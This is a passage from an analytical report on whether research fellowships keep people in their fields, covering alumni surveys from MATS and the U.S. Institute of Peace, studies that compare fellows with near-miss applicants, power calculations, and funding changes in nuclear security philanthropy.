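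Even the top of that range would be weak evidence that the fellowship itself made a difference. Most of the fellows were academics who had proposed their own projects, often on a region or conflict they already studied. Few were likely to drop the subject after ten months of paid time to work on it, and most would probably have continued without the money.

### What the peace fellows said they gained

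Former fellows rated how useful the fellowship had been to their careers in four areas, on a scale from 1 to 5. Almost all gave a 4 or 5 for increasing their knowledge of their own project, and 88% did so for expanding their network of colleagues. Research skills received the lowest ratings, which the committee thought natural for people who were already senior.

Answers to a later question seem to contradict the result on contacts. When the committee asked how the fellowship had helped, building a network in the peace and security community came last of five options, behind time for research, publishing, knowledge of old topics and knowledge of new ones. Both results could hold if fellows valued the contacts but valued the time for research more. The later question also asked only about the peace and security community, where a senior scholar may already have had most of the useful contacts.

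Answers about particular groups support that reading. About 70% of respondents said their contacts with the media had grown. For government, nonprofits and international organizations, roughly half said their contacts had grown and half said they had stayed about the same.

The fellowship did less to connect fellows with each other. Agreement that it had led to lasting relationships with staff or other fellows averaged 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the statement that it had been very valuable. About six in ten respondents had stayed in touch with at least one other fellow. Some complained of isolation. One suggested that the institute arrange regular meetings at the start, because by the time fellows noticed that nobody was meeting, it was too late to begin.

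Respondents also rated the fellowship's prestige 4.4 out of 5, though they were less sure that their peers had heard of it. The committee could check these answers against a separate survey of 65 experts, reported in the National Academies' *Perceptions of the Peace and Security Community*. One in five of those experts was not at all familiar with the fellowship. Of the 48 who rated its prestige, 61% gave it a 4 or 5.

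The review's summary gives a lower number, 43%, for that last figure. This is probably an error, because it matches the share of experts who rated their familiarity with the program, not its prestige, at 4 or 5. Either way, the credential could help a fellow only with employers who recognized it.

### Fellows before and after 2001

The committee also split the fellows by year into two groups, 72 from 1987–2001 and 41 from 2002–07. It thought the attacks of September 11, 2001 might have changed what fellows did in Washington and how they saw the program.

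| Share of respondents | 1987–2001 | 2002–07 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave media interviews | 64% | 76% |
| Appeared on TV or radio talk shows | 47% | 59% |
| Took part in congressional briefings | 22% | 17% |
| Wrote a book manuscript | 49% | 56% |
| Rated the program "excellent" | 71% | 61% |
| Thought ten months was the right length | 70% | 56% |
| Had attended an institute event since leaving | 74% | 55% |

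Later fellows seem to have spent more time with journalists and slightly less with Congress. But the groups are so small that chance could easily produce a gap of 12 percentage points, and the committee found no statistically significant difference in "excellent" ratings. The institute's staff probably also passed on requests from journalists and congressional offices, so the shift in contacts could reflect a change in how staff handled those requests rather than a change in the fellows. Attendance at later events is harder to compare because the earlier group had many more years to attend one.

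The committee did not publish the same split for the question about staying in the field, so the comparison covers only what fellows did during and soon after their stay. It can't show whether the fellowship helped careers more in one period than in the other.

### MATS alumni in 2024

MATS fellows are mostly earlier in their careers. Of the alumni who answered its 2024 survey, 40% had no degree above a bachelor's, and only 20% had a doctorate. The survey covered the first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni replied, or 46%, which implies about 157 in all. MATS planned to train 120 people in the summer of 2026 alone, so these results describe a much smaller and younger program.

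In early to mid 2024, 78% of the respondents were working on alignment. That total includes 49% who worked or interned on alignment or on control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals. The other 29% did alignment research independently. Some people choose to work that way, but others do it between grants or while they look for a job, and one respondent called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome." The 49% figure is a better measure of whether fellows found employers, although it includes interns.

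The survey also found that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common form, which 45% of them had used, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. These posts can contain good research but don't have to pass peer review, so the 68% is not a rate of academic publication.

MATS first reported that 7% of alumni, or five people, worked on AI capabilities, but later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person out of 72. Two of the original five had not completed the program in the period the report covers, and another two had replied too late to be included in the statistics. Including the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would be misleading because it would still leave out other alumni who had replied late.

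The correction is reasonable, but the categories remain hard to interpret. MATS said that respondents on the companies' safety teams generally chose "alignment/control" and that some of them also chose "capabilities". People also disagree about whether a safety job at such a company should count as a success.

### The alumni who did not answer

More than half of the alumni in the 2024 survey's target group did not reply, and this matters far more than the correction. If *q* is the share of nonrespondents who worked on alignment, the share among all alumni was

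0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × *q*

Nobody knows *q* from the survey, but it has to lie between 0 and 100%, which puts limits on the answer.

| Assumed share of nonrespondents working on alignment | Resulting share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The true share was therefore between about 36% and 90%. It was probably below 78%, because alumni who had left the field had less reason to fill in a long form about their alignment careers. But some people who stayed in the field must also have ignored the request, so a share near 36% is unlikely.

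The same method gives ranges of 23% to 77% for work or internships on alignment or control, 31% to 85% for publishing alignment research, and under 1% to about 55% for capabilities. The top of the capabilities range is very unlikely, but one positive reply out of 72 is weak evidence about the 85 or so people who did not answer.

MATS said in 2024 that it was separately researching where each of its alumni had ended up, since the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. The rate of about 80% that MATS now advertises may come from this kind of research. If that rate also held for the first four programs, about 82% of the nonrespondents would have been working on AI safety, slightly more than the share of respondents working on alignment.

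### Five months after the extension

In a smaller follow-up in 2024, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows who took part in the extension, which then lasted four months, from April to July. About five months after finishing, 11 of the 18 (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three had no job. Depending on the outcomes of the other 18, the full-time rate for all 36 could have been anywhere from 31% to 81%.

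MATS was no longer supporting these fellows when it surveyed them. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were studying for a doctorate. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of those who had hoped to do so succeeding. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety.

MATS saw the three fellows' lack of jobs as partly its own failure, and said it should have done more to help people make backup plans. Eighteen replies are too few for a reliable unemployment rate, but they do show that a fellow can be pleased with the research support during a fellowship and still lack help finding the next job.

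### The 2025 survey and its unsigned analysis

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The detailed results come from a website about MATS's selection process and need more caution than MATS's own reports. The site's home page is dated 10 May 2026 and written in the first person, but it names no author or organization. The author had access to application records, mentors' ratings and the survey data, and recommended changes to how MATS chose its autumn 2026 fellows, which suggests the author was a staff member or contractor. A language model may have written part of the site, since it describes itself as "generated" and mentions saving a note to "project memory".

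The analysis of the 2025 MATS survey includes a table of outcomes for 106 of the respondents, grouped by their latest cohort. The share at an AI safety organization ranges from 83% to 100% by cohort and is about 95% overall (101 of 106). Yet the written summary beneath the table gives the share as "50–80%+" across cohorts. Missing answers can't explain the table's higher figures, because the author counted blanks as "no", which would lower the share.

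A column headed "frontier lab" is even harder to use. The same addition puts about 86 people in it, or 81% of the group. Since the other column has 101 of the group's 106 people, at least 81 must be in both. The author doesn't define the column, so it could include any private company that works on AI, or it could be an error.

It is unlikely that 81% of respondents worked at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. When MATS invited applications for its next program, it said that over 200 alumni worked at a long list of employers, which included government bodies and nonprofits as well as frontier AI companies. MATS had supported more than 450 researchers by then.

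The survey's timing is also a problem. MATS's eighth program ran in the summer of 2025, so its fellows had just finished, or were still at MATS, when the survey went out. They make up 33 of the 106 people in the table, and for some of them the "AI safety organization" may have been MATS itself. After its summer 2023 program, MATS had said a fellow's career path was difficult to judge until 3 to 12 months after the program.

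The 2025 survey supports only the conclusion that most of the alumni who chose to reply were working in AI safety. MATS knows how many people received the questionnaire, and if it published the response rate, readers could calculate limits like those for 2024. The 2025 survey appears to be the latest MATS alumni survey with published results.

### Skills, credentials, contacts and references

The survey answers are more useful for understanding how fellowships help. A fellow can gain a skill, a credential that employers recognize, contacts, or a reference from someone who has seen the work. These benefits often come together. A good paper, for example, can teach the fellow something, strengthen a résumé and give the mentor something to praise in a reference. However, the surveys had separate questions about most of these benefits.

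| Benefit | U.S. Institute of Peace, 2008 | MATS, 2024 | MATS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Lowest of four career benefits | 49% said it helped in job applications | Named by 32 |
| Credential | Prestige averaged 4.4 out of 5 | 38% said it helped in job applications | Named by 30 |
| Contacts | 88% rated a larger network 4 or 5 | 63% met a research collaborator | Named by 24 |
| Reference | No result | No separate result | Named by 21 |

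Numbers in different columns can't be compared directly because the questions differed. In both years, MATS alumni named skill more often than a credential.

The unsigned analysis of the 2025 answers nevertheless concludes that connections and stronger résumés dominated and that alumni named skills less often. The overview page for the same group of analyses, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, repeats the claim. The claim is wrong about the most common single answer, which was skill, with 32 mentions. It would be right only if the author had combined résumés, connections and references into one group, which received 75 mentions in total. Respondents could name more than one benefit, so those 75 mentions could come from far fewer than 75 people.

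The 2025 answers suggest that skill and recognition both matter. The differences between 32, 30 and 24 mentions are too small to show which matters more, which a funder would want to know when choosing between longer mentoring and a shorter trial.

References deserve more attention than the surveys gave them. Fellows know that a mentor agreed to recommend them, but they usually don't know how much weight the employer gave the recommendation. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and identified standardizing mentors' evaluations of fellows as one improvement. This suggests that employers have some use for mentors' opinions.

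The peace fellows and the MATS alumni differed most on mentoring. The institute fell furthest short of its fellows' expectations in this area, while 72% of MATS alumni in 2024 called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value. Career stage probably explains much of the difference, since an established professor needs time more than instruction, while a recent graduate may never have worked with an experienced researcher. The Stanton program takes both assistant professors and doctoral students, so its younger fellows may have more in common with MATS alumni than with its older fellows.

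In the 2024 survey, 82% of MATS alumni rated their peers that highly, a larger share than for mentors. When the summer 2023 fellows finished the program, however, 61% told MATS that at least half its value had come from their mentor. The two questions are too different to show that fellows changed their minds, but both sets of answers indicate that working with other people was a large part of what MATS offered.

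These are the most favorable survey results for cohort training. MATS fellows shared offices, meals and housing, and most of those who replied found a collaborator. The peace fellows worked in the same institute, but some of their colleagues were rarely in the office and little brought them together, so sharing a building was evidently not enough. People who liked working in groups may also have been more likely to apply to MATS or answer its survey.

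Both groups valued time to work without other duties. The institute's fellows rated this above every other kind of help, and one MATS respondent said it was "amazing" to focus on research for two months without thinking about food or logistics. Both also wanted more contact after they left. The peace fellows most often suggested an alumni program, and 46% of MATS alumni said they would benefit from introductions to more research collaborators.

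### Guesses about what would have happened otherwise

A few questions in these surveys come close to measuring R0, the outcome without the fellowship. The peace fellows were asked whether the experience had given them professional expertise they would not have developed otherwise. They agreed with this more strongly than with the statement that they had formed lasting relationships, but gaining expertise does not necessarily mean that their careers changed.

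In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of respondents had published anything on alignment, so the 78% presumably refers to those with a publication. Combining the two answers also makes the effect look more certain than it is, because someone who answered "possibly" may still think the paper would have appeared anyway. Fourteen percent said the program had sped up their work by one to six months, and 10% said it had done so by more than six months.

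Thirty percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests they were already strongly committed to the field. Their R0 was probably high, since people willing to work unpaid are unlikely to give up on a field because one program rejects them. They could still have needed the mentor, the office or the introductions, so the answer is better evidence about the stipend's effect than about the program's.

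Fellows describe both kinds of influence. One MATS alumnus said that skills and a workshop paper from the program led directly to a job in alignment. In a testimonial that MATS chose for its own website, in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Robert Krzyzanowski says he was already strongly interested in alignment but had few relevant skills and little idea of how to begin.

The 2024 survey is more balanced, because MATS also asked whether the program had done any harm and published some of the complaints. One respondent said they would have become a better engineer by staying in a machine-learning job. Another had strained relations with their doctoral supervisor by leaving temporarily to work on something unrelated. A third found the experience slightly negative overall, felt out of place among AI safety researchers and became less involved. Alumni surveys are especially likely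 to miss people like the third, because they have the least reason to reply.

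## Studies that compare fellows with similar people who missed out

Researchers can look at what rejected applicants did without the fellowship, whereas alumni can only guess what they would have done. Most rejected applicants are a poor match for the fellows, so researchers estimate R0 from those who just missed the selection cutoff.

### How a cutoff comparison works

Suppose a program ranks 500 applicants and funds the top 100. A different reviewer might easily have swapped the 100th applicant, who gets a fellowship, with the 101st, who doesn't. A researcher could take the applicants ranked 81st to 120th and find out where all 40 work three years later. The retention rate of the 20 who got in minus that of the 20 who missed out is an estimate of the fellowship's added effect.

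Economists call the full version a regression discontinuity design. The researcher plots the outcome against the selection score, fits a line on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. The lines account for people with higher scores tending to do better even without the fellowship.

The design assumes that, without the fellowship, outcomes would change smoothly with the score, with no jump at the cutoff. This assumption fails if a committee moves its favorites across the cutoff. Researchers can't test it directly, but they can check whether people on both sides had similar records before they applied and whether the program followed its own ranking. Even a sound result applies only to people near the cutoff. The highest-ranked fellows may have gained less because they had more alternatives, or gained more because they could make better use of the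 year.

### Postdoctoral fellowships and early-career grants

*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers all applications, successful or not, made from 1980 to 2000 for postdoctoral fellowships from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. A fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Ordinary regression, which does not depend on the funding cutoff, gave a similar estimate.

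Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, doubted that the cutoff was sharp enough for this method. They interviewed NIH staff and learned that each institute weighs its own research priorities as well as the review scores. About one in eight decisions departed from the order of the scores, and in some rounds one in five did.

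They therefore matched funded applicants with unfunded ones who had similar scores and backgrounds. Their main sample was 14,276 people who applied between 1996 and 2008, whose NIH funding they followed through 2015. A fellowship made people 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points more likely to later win an R01, the grant that usually marks the start of an independent research career. It also reduced the share who never applied for further NIH funding by about 10 points.

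Matching can remove only the differences that appear in researchers' data, so some selection effect probably remains in the estimates by Heggeness and colleagues. They argue that the institutes couldn't see anything that was missing from the study's data, but staff read whole applications, which contain more than a score and a list of degrees.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines the Dutch research council's early-career grants of €250,000. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring further success. The council used a hard cutoff, which made it possible to compare the two lowest-ranked winners in a competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

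| Outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a midcareer grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a midcareer grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

The winners did not publish more or receive more citations as a result of the grant. Some of their advantage came from being more likely to apply again. If the winners had applied as often as they did but succeeded only at the losers' rate of one application in four, about 15% would have won a midcareer grant, which accounts for 5 of the 16 percentage points in the gap. Bol and colleagues found that many losers had stayed in academia but decided not to compete, and that leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain their lower application rate.

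A newer British study had similar results. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 applicants to the Medical Research Council who had reached the last stage of selection, half of whom won an award. They weighted the two groups to make them similar in age, past funding and publication record. Winners later brought in more research money but did not publish more. Women who won were cited more than women who did not, but there was no such difference among men. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, on medical researchers in Russia, also reports no gain in publications over rejected applicants.

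### Studies that measure entry into a career

Teach For America, which recruits college graduates to teach in low-income communities, is a closer parallel to a fellowship pipeline. *Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline* (Jung, Robinson and Loeb, 2025) studied its part-time tutoring fellowship for college students, using the admissions cutoff and data on about 6,000 applicants from seven rounds between 2021 and 2024. Tutoring raised the share who later applied to the organization's teaching program from 6.7% to nearly 19%.

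The increase was 14 points among students who were not studying education, though that estimate is less certain than the overall one. There was little effect among education majors, most of whom had already decided to teach. One would expect this where R0 is high.

Applying is only the first step toward a teaching job, and Jung and colleagues could not tell whether rejected tutors became teachers by another route. Some of the increase may reflect loyalty to one organization rather than a new interest in the profession. In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, Dobbie and Fryer (2015) come closer to measuring retention. They surveyed former applicants to the teaching program itself and, again using the cutoff, found that taking part made people more likely to work in education.

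### What the results imply for a year in a small field

These studies give more support for the idea that winning helps people's careers than for the idea that it makes them publish more. Dutch and British winners went on to get more money without publishing more, and the Dutch winners were also more likely to become professors. A nuclear security or AI safety fellowship could therefore keep people in the field even if its fellows published no more than rejected applicants.

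The effects on careers are also much smaller than the retention rates that fellowship programs advertise. Across all applicants, an award raised the chance of later winning an R01 by about 5 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 9, and of applying for a Dutch midcareer grant by 19. If a year at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) raised retention by 5 to 10 points, it would have kept only one to three of CFR's 26 Stanton fellows in the field. That could still be worth the money, since one influential person can matter a good deal in a field with so few specialists.

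Fellowships may have a different effect in nuclear security. A biomedical researcher who loses an NIH fellowship can often work as a postdoc on a mentor's grant, so the NIH studies compare one kind of training with another. A historian of deterrence may have no comparable second option, which would make the fellowship matter more. Unsuccessful Dutch applicants were also reluctant to try again, which is more worrying in a field with only a few competitions a year. On the other hand, a €250,000 grant pays for much more than a year-long Stanton fellowship, and many CFR fellows, like the education majors, had already chosen their career.

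### What exists for nuclear security and AI fellowships

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for evaluations of 17 AI safety and AI policy programs, including MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the Horizon Fellowship. None had published results from a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomized trial. Programs that addressed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own reports. The nearest study she found compared attendees of effective altruism conferences with other people.

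Unpublished studies may exist. In a reply to the audit, MATS said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had done several detailed internal investigations of its impact but had not published them. MATS did not say whether the investigations included rejected applicants.

The audit did not cover nuclear security. The rosters, annual reports and program descriptions from the Stanton hosts, the NNSA program and Scoville contain no follow-up of rejected applicants, though one may exist elsewhere.

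*Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* shows that a small field can at least attempt such a follow-up. It covers a US program for cancer researchers who wanted to study how proven treatments and practices come into use. The evaluators used public records of publications and federal grants to follow all 102 people who applied between 2014 and 2017, of whom 55 became fellows and 47 did not. They removed identifying details from the abstracts before judging which ones belonged to the field. The two groups were similar on several demographic characteristics but may still have differed in promise.

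### Designing the missing study

A program that ranks its applicants already has most of what it needs. The study could run as follows.

1. On the application form, ask everyone for permission to use their scores and follow their careers.
2. Save the final ranking, the cutoff and any decision that departs from the ranking.
3. Before looking at anyone's later job, write down which jobs count as part of the field and when to check.
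4. Trace fellows and near-miss applicants in the same way, with the person who classifies the jobs unaware of who had the fellowship.
5. Compare the two groups within each cohort, and publish the result whatever it is.

The last step needs a commitment in advance because, as one reader of the audit pointed out, a program could otherwise analyze its old data privately and release the results only if they were favorable.

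Choosing a useful cutoff is hard. In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants to its empirical track, giving 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical ability and 15% to soft skills. The score helped decide whose applications the mentors saw. Comparing people just above and just below that score cutoff would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship, because mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the usual way.

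The better comparison at MATS is between applicants who received an offer and those whom mentors ranked but did not choose. Mentors rank applicants for their own streams, so each stream has its own cutoff. A researcher would therefore have to compare applicants within each stream before combining the results.

Thomas-Walters suggests checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. At MATS, the longest extension ends about 15 months after a fellow starts, so a check at 18 months leaves little time to see whether fellows find work elsewhere. A second check at three years would help. If fellows were much more likely than near-miss applicants to work full time on AI safety at 18 months, but equally likely at three years, the program would have helped fellows enter the field sooner without increasing the number who stayed.

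A lottery among applicants near the cutoff would give clearer evidence of a fellowship's effect than comparing those ranked just above and below it. MATS objects that only a few years may remain before AI reaches human-level ability, so every cohort matters and even slightly worse selection could be a significant loss. This objection is weaker for applicants whom selectors can barely tell apart, and application data only partly predicted mentors' later ratings. The objection does not apply to the cutoff study, which would not change any admission decisions.

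### How large an effect one cohort could reveal

Suppose a program can follow 120 people on each side of its cutoff, and half of those who missed out stay in the field. The usual threshold for statistical significance, a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives the 1.96 below. Requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, adds 0.84.

Smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/120 + 1/120)]

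= 2.80 × √0.00417

= 2.80 × 0.0645

= 0.181, or about 18 percentage points

The 0.0645 is the standard error, the typical amount by which the difference between two groups of this size would vary by chance. For the study to have a good chance of detecting a difference, retention would have to be about 68% among fellows, against 50% among the others. If the true effect were 9 percentage points, the same as the Dutch effect on professorships, the study would fail to detect it about seven times in ten.

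Even this is optimistic, because MATS planned for only 120 fellows in summer 2026, so a group of 120 would include its best applicants as well as those near the cutoff. Using only the 40 people nearest the cutoff on each side would make the groups more alike but raise the smallest detectable difference to 31 points. Fitting lines to the scores, as in a full regression discontinuity design, usually requires considerably more people than a simple comparison of two groups.

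Pooling cohorts helps because chance differences tend to cancel out as the groups grow. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so quadrupling that number halves the difference a study can detect.

| Cohorts pooled | People on each side | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 18 points |
| 2 | 240 | 13 points |
| 4 | 480 | 9 points |
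| 9 | 1,080 | 6 points |

Detecting an effect of 5 points, about the size of the NIH effect on R01 grants, would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. CFR could not do this alone, because even with all 26 of its fellows and 26 near-miss applicants, it could detect only a difference of about 39 points or more. The Stanton hosts would have to combine their records over many years, and Thomas-Walters recommends pooling across AI programs for the same reason. The programs would first have to agree on what counts as working in the field, and pooling would not correct a bias that every cohort shares.

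### Rejected applicants who join another fellowship

Someone who narrowly misses MATS may join another AI safety program a few months later, or get into MATS on the next attempt. The comparison group then includes people who had much the same training. Suppose a fellowship raises retention by 20 percentage points, and 30% of near-miss applicants join another that is equally effective. The difference between the groups falls to 14 points, and a study needs about twice as many people to detect it.

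Excluding unsuccessful applicants who won other awards can also bias the comparison. Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 of the 451 unsuccessful last-stage applicants because another funder had given them an early-career award. Those 45 were probably among the strongest of the unsuccessful group, so leaving them out may make the council's award look more valuable than it was.

It is safer to keep everyone in their original group and first report the effect of receiving an offer, which is 14 points in this example. If everyone with an offer accepts it and 30% of the others find a fellowship elsewhere, the gap in participation is 70 percentage points. Dividing 14 by 0.7 gives the 20-point effect of having any fellowship, provided the other programs are equally good. The 14-point effect is more relevant to a donor deciding whether to fund one more program, since some of the people it turns away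 will find a place elsewhere, while a donor deciding whether fellowships are worth funding in general needs the 20-point effect.

This blurring may get worse in AI safety. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) urges every program to direct people in its rejection letters toward further training or a better-suited fellowship. This is good advice for the applicants, but a program that follows it should also ask rejected applicants later which fellowships they joined.

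## Who hires the fellows in each field

Fellows can stay in a field after their stipend ends only if an employer there can pay them. Nuclear security and AI safety share several kinds of employer, but AI safety also has companies that pay researchers from revenue and investment. Within each field, technical and policy people tend to depend on different funding sources.

| Trainee | Main employers | Main sources of salaries |
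|---|---|---|
| Nuclear scientist or engineer | National laboratories, other contractors, NNSA | Federal budget |
| Nuclear policy scholar | Universities, think tanks, other nonprofits, government | University funds, foundations, public budgets |
| Technical AI safety researcher | Frontier AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes, universities | Company money, donors, public budgets |
| AI policy specialist | Government offices, think tanks, other nonprofits | Public budgets, donors |

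Nuclear policy scholars rely heavily on foundation funding. Since 2021, MacArthur has left the field, the Stanton Foundation has begun to close, and Carnegie has made what it calls its final grant to the Scoville fellowship.

### MacArthur's exit

The MacArthur Foundation gave roughly $100 million in nuclear grants from 2015 to 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The Carnegie Corporation of New York has given about $180 million in nuclear grants since 1983, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026). Carnegie is now the field's largest philanthropic funder, but MacArthur gave more than half as much in six years as Carnegie has in over four decades.

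MacArthur Foundation staff explain in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they "did not see a line of sight" to the program's goals in the time allowed. The foundation then spent about $30 million over three years on closing grants and ended the program in 2024. Its evaluators assessed most of that money against four aims, rating progress as none, some, mixed or good.

| Aim of the closing grants | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
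|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organizations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge prevailing theory, especially about deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Support the field's established organizations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

The first aim is closest to a fellowship's. Some alumni of the grantees' programs found staff jobs in the field, but the evaluators had only anecdotes about them and gave no placement rate. A few grantees also observed that women and people of color new to the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and undesirable working conditions.

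That observation comes from a handful of organizations, so the number of people who left is unknown. It should still concern anyone who funds a pipeline, because recruiting newcomers does little for a field that cannot afford to employ them a few years later. The evaluators also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves. The MacArthur Foundation nonetheless put most of the grants in its last round into recruitment. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* lists 14 awards, nine of them for empowering new voices and underrepresented communities.

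MacArthur aimed to give established organizations flexible support, which it did, and all ten took steps to raise money elsewhere. Nearly half had secured some replacement funding by the time of the evaluation. Despite the "good" rating for this group, most of these organizations, where a former fellow might hope to work, still doubted that they could keep working as before.

The evaluators conducted 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024, about half of them with grantees. Grantees who have depended on a foundation's money may be polite about the foundation, even when it is leaving. They had less reason to exaggerate their chances of finding other donors, so their worries about money are probably the most reliable part of the evaluation.

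### How much of the money came back

Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) expected MacArthur's departure to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, after accounting for new donors. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* agrees there was a shortfall but argues that some media accounts exaggerated it.

Philanthropic funding also seems to have fallen before MacArthur left. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, cites a database of peace and security grants that shows totals of $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019 and $27.2 million in 2021. The 2021 figure may be too low because foundations can be slow to report their grants, and one large multiyear award can inflate a single year's total. Even so, the decline is too large to attribute to one donor's decision in 2021.

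A group of funders has since tried to fill some of the gap. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that Carnegie, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge would distribute $10.2 million over two years. That would be $5.1 million a year, almost exactly Toma's estimate.

But much of this money came from a donor already in the field. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) puts the first round at $5.44 million for 12 projects. Carnegie's own list of awards shows that it gave almost $3 million to eight of them. The other donors therefore supplied about $2.5 million, some of which may also have gone to nuclear work without the consortium.

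Nearly 500 applications arrived for those 12 awards, a success rate of about 2.4%. Some organizations may have applied more than once, so the number of groups seeking funding may be lower, but clearly many more people want to do nuclear work than the consortium can pay.

The 12 projects include wargames, private dialogues between rival states, and computer models of the effects of a nuclear war, but no fellowships. Each will probably employ some researchers, and a junior analyst could spend a year or two on one, but the work ends with the grant. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) asks applicants to show a clear, plausible link between their activities and lower nuclear risk. A wargame designer can describe that link more easily than a fellowship director, whose results depend on what young fellows do over the following decades.

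### Carnegie's last grant to Scoville

The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship* lists nine grants to the fellowship since 2009. The newest, dated 11 December 2025, is titled "As a final grant for the Scoville Peace Fellowship" and runs for 24 months. Carnegie gives no reason for stopping, and its grant description praises the fellowship for launching the careers of top professionals.

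Carnegie's final grant is worth $320,000, or $160,000 a year, so Scoville has until about the end of 2027 to replace it. The Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Funders and Financials* also lists Longview Philanthropy, the New-Land Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Ploughshares and individual donors. The program is still running and accepted applications for fall 2026.

Carnegie also still funds training for new people. In the same set of awards, it gave $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology for an accelerator program on AI and nuclear policy, and $300,000 to Dartmouth College to teach emerging scholars how to model the effects of nuclear weapons. Both programs are more specialized than Scoville. One round of grants isn't enough to establish a change of strategy, but graduates who want a general start in the field may find fewer donors willing to pay for it.

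The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation announced at least one new program, the Nuclear Ethics and Security Fellowship, in June 2026 (*Carnegie Council and HFG Launch Nuclear Ethics and Security Fellowship*). The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, which runs the fellowship, is separate from the Carnegie Corporation.

### The Stanton fellowships after the foundation

In November 2025, 13 current Stanton fellows presented their research in Washington at their annual seminar. The MIT Security Studies Program also invited former fellows, to celebrate 15 years of the fellowship and "mark the sunset of the Foundation." The Stanton Foundation no longer accepts proposals.

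Unlike MacArthur, the Stanton Foundation funded its nuclear security work in advance, giving institutions money to pursue its aims until at least 2045. It now directs people to MIT's Center for Nuclear Security Policy for the fellowships and other American programs, and to the Hertie School in Germany for programs elsewhere.

The MIT center began with a $45 million gift in 2024. According to MIT News' *Enabled by a significant gift, MIT’s Security Studies Program launches the Center*, the money would create three fellowships for junior scholars and pay for senior researchers, conferences, visiting fellows from abroad and faculty research. If MIT spread the gift evenly until 2045, it would have about $2.1 million a year, ignoring investment returns. Thirteen fellows at $100,000 each would use $1.3 million of that, so MIT could hardly pay for a class as large as the last one and all the other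 items unless the other hosts have their own money.

At least three hosts, including the Council on Foreign Relations, have Stanton fellows for 2026–27. Kurt Klein, a fellow at RAND, has a doctorate in policy analysis from RAND's own graduate school (*Stanton Fellows*). Do Young Lee, the fellow at the MIT Security Studies Program, is a political scientist who works on nuclear weapons and alliances (*Do Young Lee*).

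The situation at Stanford is less clear. CISAC, a center there that used to host Stanton fellows, mentions neither the fellowship nor the Stanton Foundation in its announcement of fellows for 2026–27. It may have left the name out, since it thanks only two foundations by name. One is MacArthur, which it thanks for supporting a nuclear security fellow whose title includes MacArthur's name. Some MacArthur money, probably committed before that foundation's exit, is evidently still paying for nuclear research.

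CISAC's list also shows nuclear scholars relying on money meant for other purposes. Four of its nine predoctoral and postdoctoral fellows work on nuclear subjects. Marc Reyes, a historian of India's atomic energy program, came on a fellowship in US–India security funded by the Motwani Jadeja Foundation. Jacob Fritchie, who studies radiation detectors for safeguards, holds an NNSA fellowship and interns at Sandia National Laboratories.

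Do Young Lee was a postdoctoral fellow in San Diego and Oslo before he went to MIT. When a donor stops funding a fellowship like his, someone who may already be well trained loses a year of employment in the field.

### Federal jobs in 2025 and 2026

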